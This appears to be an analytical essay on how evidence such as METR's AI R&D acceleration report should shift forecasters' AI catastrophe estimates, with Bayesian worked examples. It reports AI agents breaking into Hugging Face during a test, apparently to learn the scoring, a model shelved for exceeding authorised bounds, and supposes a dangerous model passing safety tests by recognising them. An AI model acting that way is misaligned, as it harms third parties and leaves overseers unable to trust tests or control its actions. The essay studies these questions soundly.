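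Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Two weeks later, OpenAI published richer data on its own research and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily, so if AI help were enough to double the pace of progress, OpenAI should probably have seen a larger gain. Together, the two results support the feedback loop less than METR's result does alone.

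### Forecasters' own accounts

Few people say how much a change in their timeline changed their catastrophe estimate. Eli Lifland did so in 2022, the year AI made a breakthrough on MATH, a set of competition-style maths problems. In a comment under his post *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI risk* (Lifland, 2022), he gave a median date for AGI of about 2050. He wrote that his shorter timeline should raise his probability of AI doom by 2100 "a bit", and guessed that he would end up between 20% and 60%. He attributed most of that wide range to still working out his views rather than to the maths result.

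The same result led another forecaster to expect to lose a bet against fast AI progress, but his median date for AGI moved only a few years closer. He had looked at the problems himself and decided they were easier than their reputation suggested. A surprising score can show that a test was easier than people thought, as well as that AI has improved.

By November 2026 Lifland sounded far more alarmed. His median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" had moved from about 2030 to 2027, and METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this milestone roughly when a company would rather have only AIs doing its research than the world's best human AI researchers working without AI. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Lifland as very worried that humanity might lose control of its future "within 3-12 months".

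This alarm doesn't have to mean a higher conditional risk. Even someone who, like Ruth, thinks AGI is equally dangerous whenever it comes would see more risk in the next few years if AGI seemed likely to come sooner. Mother Jones describes a general shift in which people who had feared rogue superintelligence in perhaps a decade began to fear it within a few years.

In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, Häggström (2026) quotes Cotra as calling METR's report on the speed of research the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, "much bigger" than that summer's attack on Hugging Face. She ranks the report higher, even though the attack was actual misbehaviour, because she thinks the feedback loop could soon produce AI able to overpower humanity. For her, the report therefore bears on the date, the speed of takeoff and the power of the resulting systems.

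### The break-in and the shelved model

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Two months later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

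Both events are mainly evidence about conditional risk, whether AGI is 5 or 50 years away. They suggest that training for high scores can produce systems that disregard what their developers want, and that this problem hasn't disappeared as models have improved. The break-in also took considerable skill, so it is some evidence about when AGI will arrive.

The likelihood ratio is probably modest. The agents were being tested on hacking, so an attack on the wrong target is less surprising than if they had been writing reports. Nothing in METR's account suggests the agents were trying to gain lasting power. But large numbers of them joined an attack that nobody had asked for, and many people would have thought this much less likely if current training reliably kept AI within bounds.

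The events can also lower a catastrophe estimate, because people noticed the failures and developers responded. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. In September, after further incidents, it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that recorded work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and that growth sped up significantly after the break-in. Someone who had expected companies to ignore such failures should be somewhat reassured. The pauses may also have delayed AGI slightly.

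This evidence has limits as well. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI didn't work out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. A week's delay matters little after a break-in but could matter a great deal with a system able to copy itself. The pauses were also short. By early December OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi, in *AI #197*, calls the latest frontier model. A company might stop for two weeks but not for two years, especially with a competitor close behind.

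### When progress surprises a sceptic

Some evidence affects conditional risk only because it makes a broader worldview less credible. Suppose a sceptic is 90% confident that the world changes slowly. He puts conditional risk at 1% if it does and 20% if it doesn't, so his overall estimate, assuming that AGI is certain to come, is 2.9%. He then sees a result that shows no sign of danger but had a 5% chance of occurring if change is slow and a 50% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 10 to 1 against slow change, so his confidence in it falls to about 47% and his catastrophe estimate rises to 11%.

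He could object that slow progress and a resilient world are separate beliefs, and that he has given up only the first. This is reasonable if he always treated them as separate. A good test is what he would have concluded from the opposite result. In the example, an unsurprising result should have raised his confidence in slow change to about 94% and lowered his catastrophe estimate to about 2%. If he used to lower his catastrophe estimate when AI failed at something, he has to raise it when AI succeeds.

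The same result changes people's estimates by different amounts. Someone who initially gave slow change only a 10% probability would lower it to about 1%, a drop of 9 points compared with the sceptic's 43. This may be why reactions to METR's report varied. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi changed his views only slightly because he had already expected the result. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

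A surprise counts against a view only if another view made the result more likely. Kokotajlo had given acceleration like this about a 4% chance. If it had a 40% chance under a rival theory, he should become much more confident in that theory. If it had about a 4% chance under every theory, a statistical fluke or a faulty measurement deserves more attention. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) raised the possibility of a measurement problem with Claude Opus 4.6's score, because nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or an artefact of a test that had become too easy.

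### When two camps move in opposite directions

People sometimes disagree about AI because they look at different evidence. Hanania suggests in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that those who see AI as a normal technology look at markets, while those who expect utopia or disaster listen to people in the industry. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam prefers data from inside OpenAI and Google. In that data, the tasks that AI completes reliably are much shorter than benchmarks imply, and the gap is growing. He thinks this discredits forecasts of imminent superintelligence. But someone who expects AI to master messy work soon after checkable work could accept the same data and keep a short timeline.

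But the same evidence can also move two people's estimates in opposite directions without either person making a mistake. Suppose Marta and Jonas both hear that a developer found its model breaking rules and shelved it. They agree that this news is twice as likely if models tend to go badly wrong as if they don't, and twice as likely if developers stop when they see danger as if they carry on. They treat these two claims as independent. They also agree that conditional risk is 2% if models don't tend to go wrong. If models do, it is 15% if developers stop and 50% if they carry on.

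| | Marta, before and after | Jonas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Models tend to go badly wrong | 20% → 33% | 90% → 95% |
| Developers stop when they see danger | 90% → 95% | 20% → 33% |
| Conditional risk | 5.3% → 6.9% | 38.9% → 36.4% |

Marta's estimate rises because she already trusted developers and mostly learned that the model misbehaved. Jonas's estimate falls because he already expected misbehaviour and mostly learned that someone stopped. Their estimates end up slightly closer together.

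Their disagreement is harder to resolve if they also disagree about what evidence a dangerous model would produce. Suppose the developer's next model passes every safety test, which both think a safe model would do 90% of the time. Marta thinks a dangerous model would pass 30% of the time, so her probability that models tend to go wrong falls from 33% to 14%. Jonas expects a dangerous model to recognise the tests and pass 85% of the time, so his stays at about 94%. Running the same tests again won't help, because he thinks a dangerous model that passed once would pass again. They would need a test that both expect a dangerous model to fail, such as one it can't distinguish from ordinary use.

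Marta and Jonas could look for such a test in advance by each writing down how likely every result is under both views. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study did something similar, and even their best crux was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Writing the numbers down would at least stop Marta and Jonas from deciding afterwards that they had expected whatever happened.
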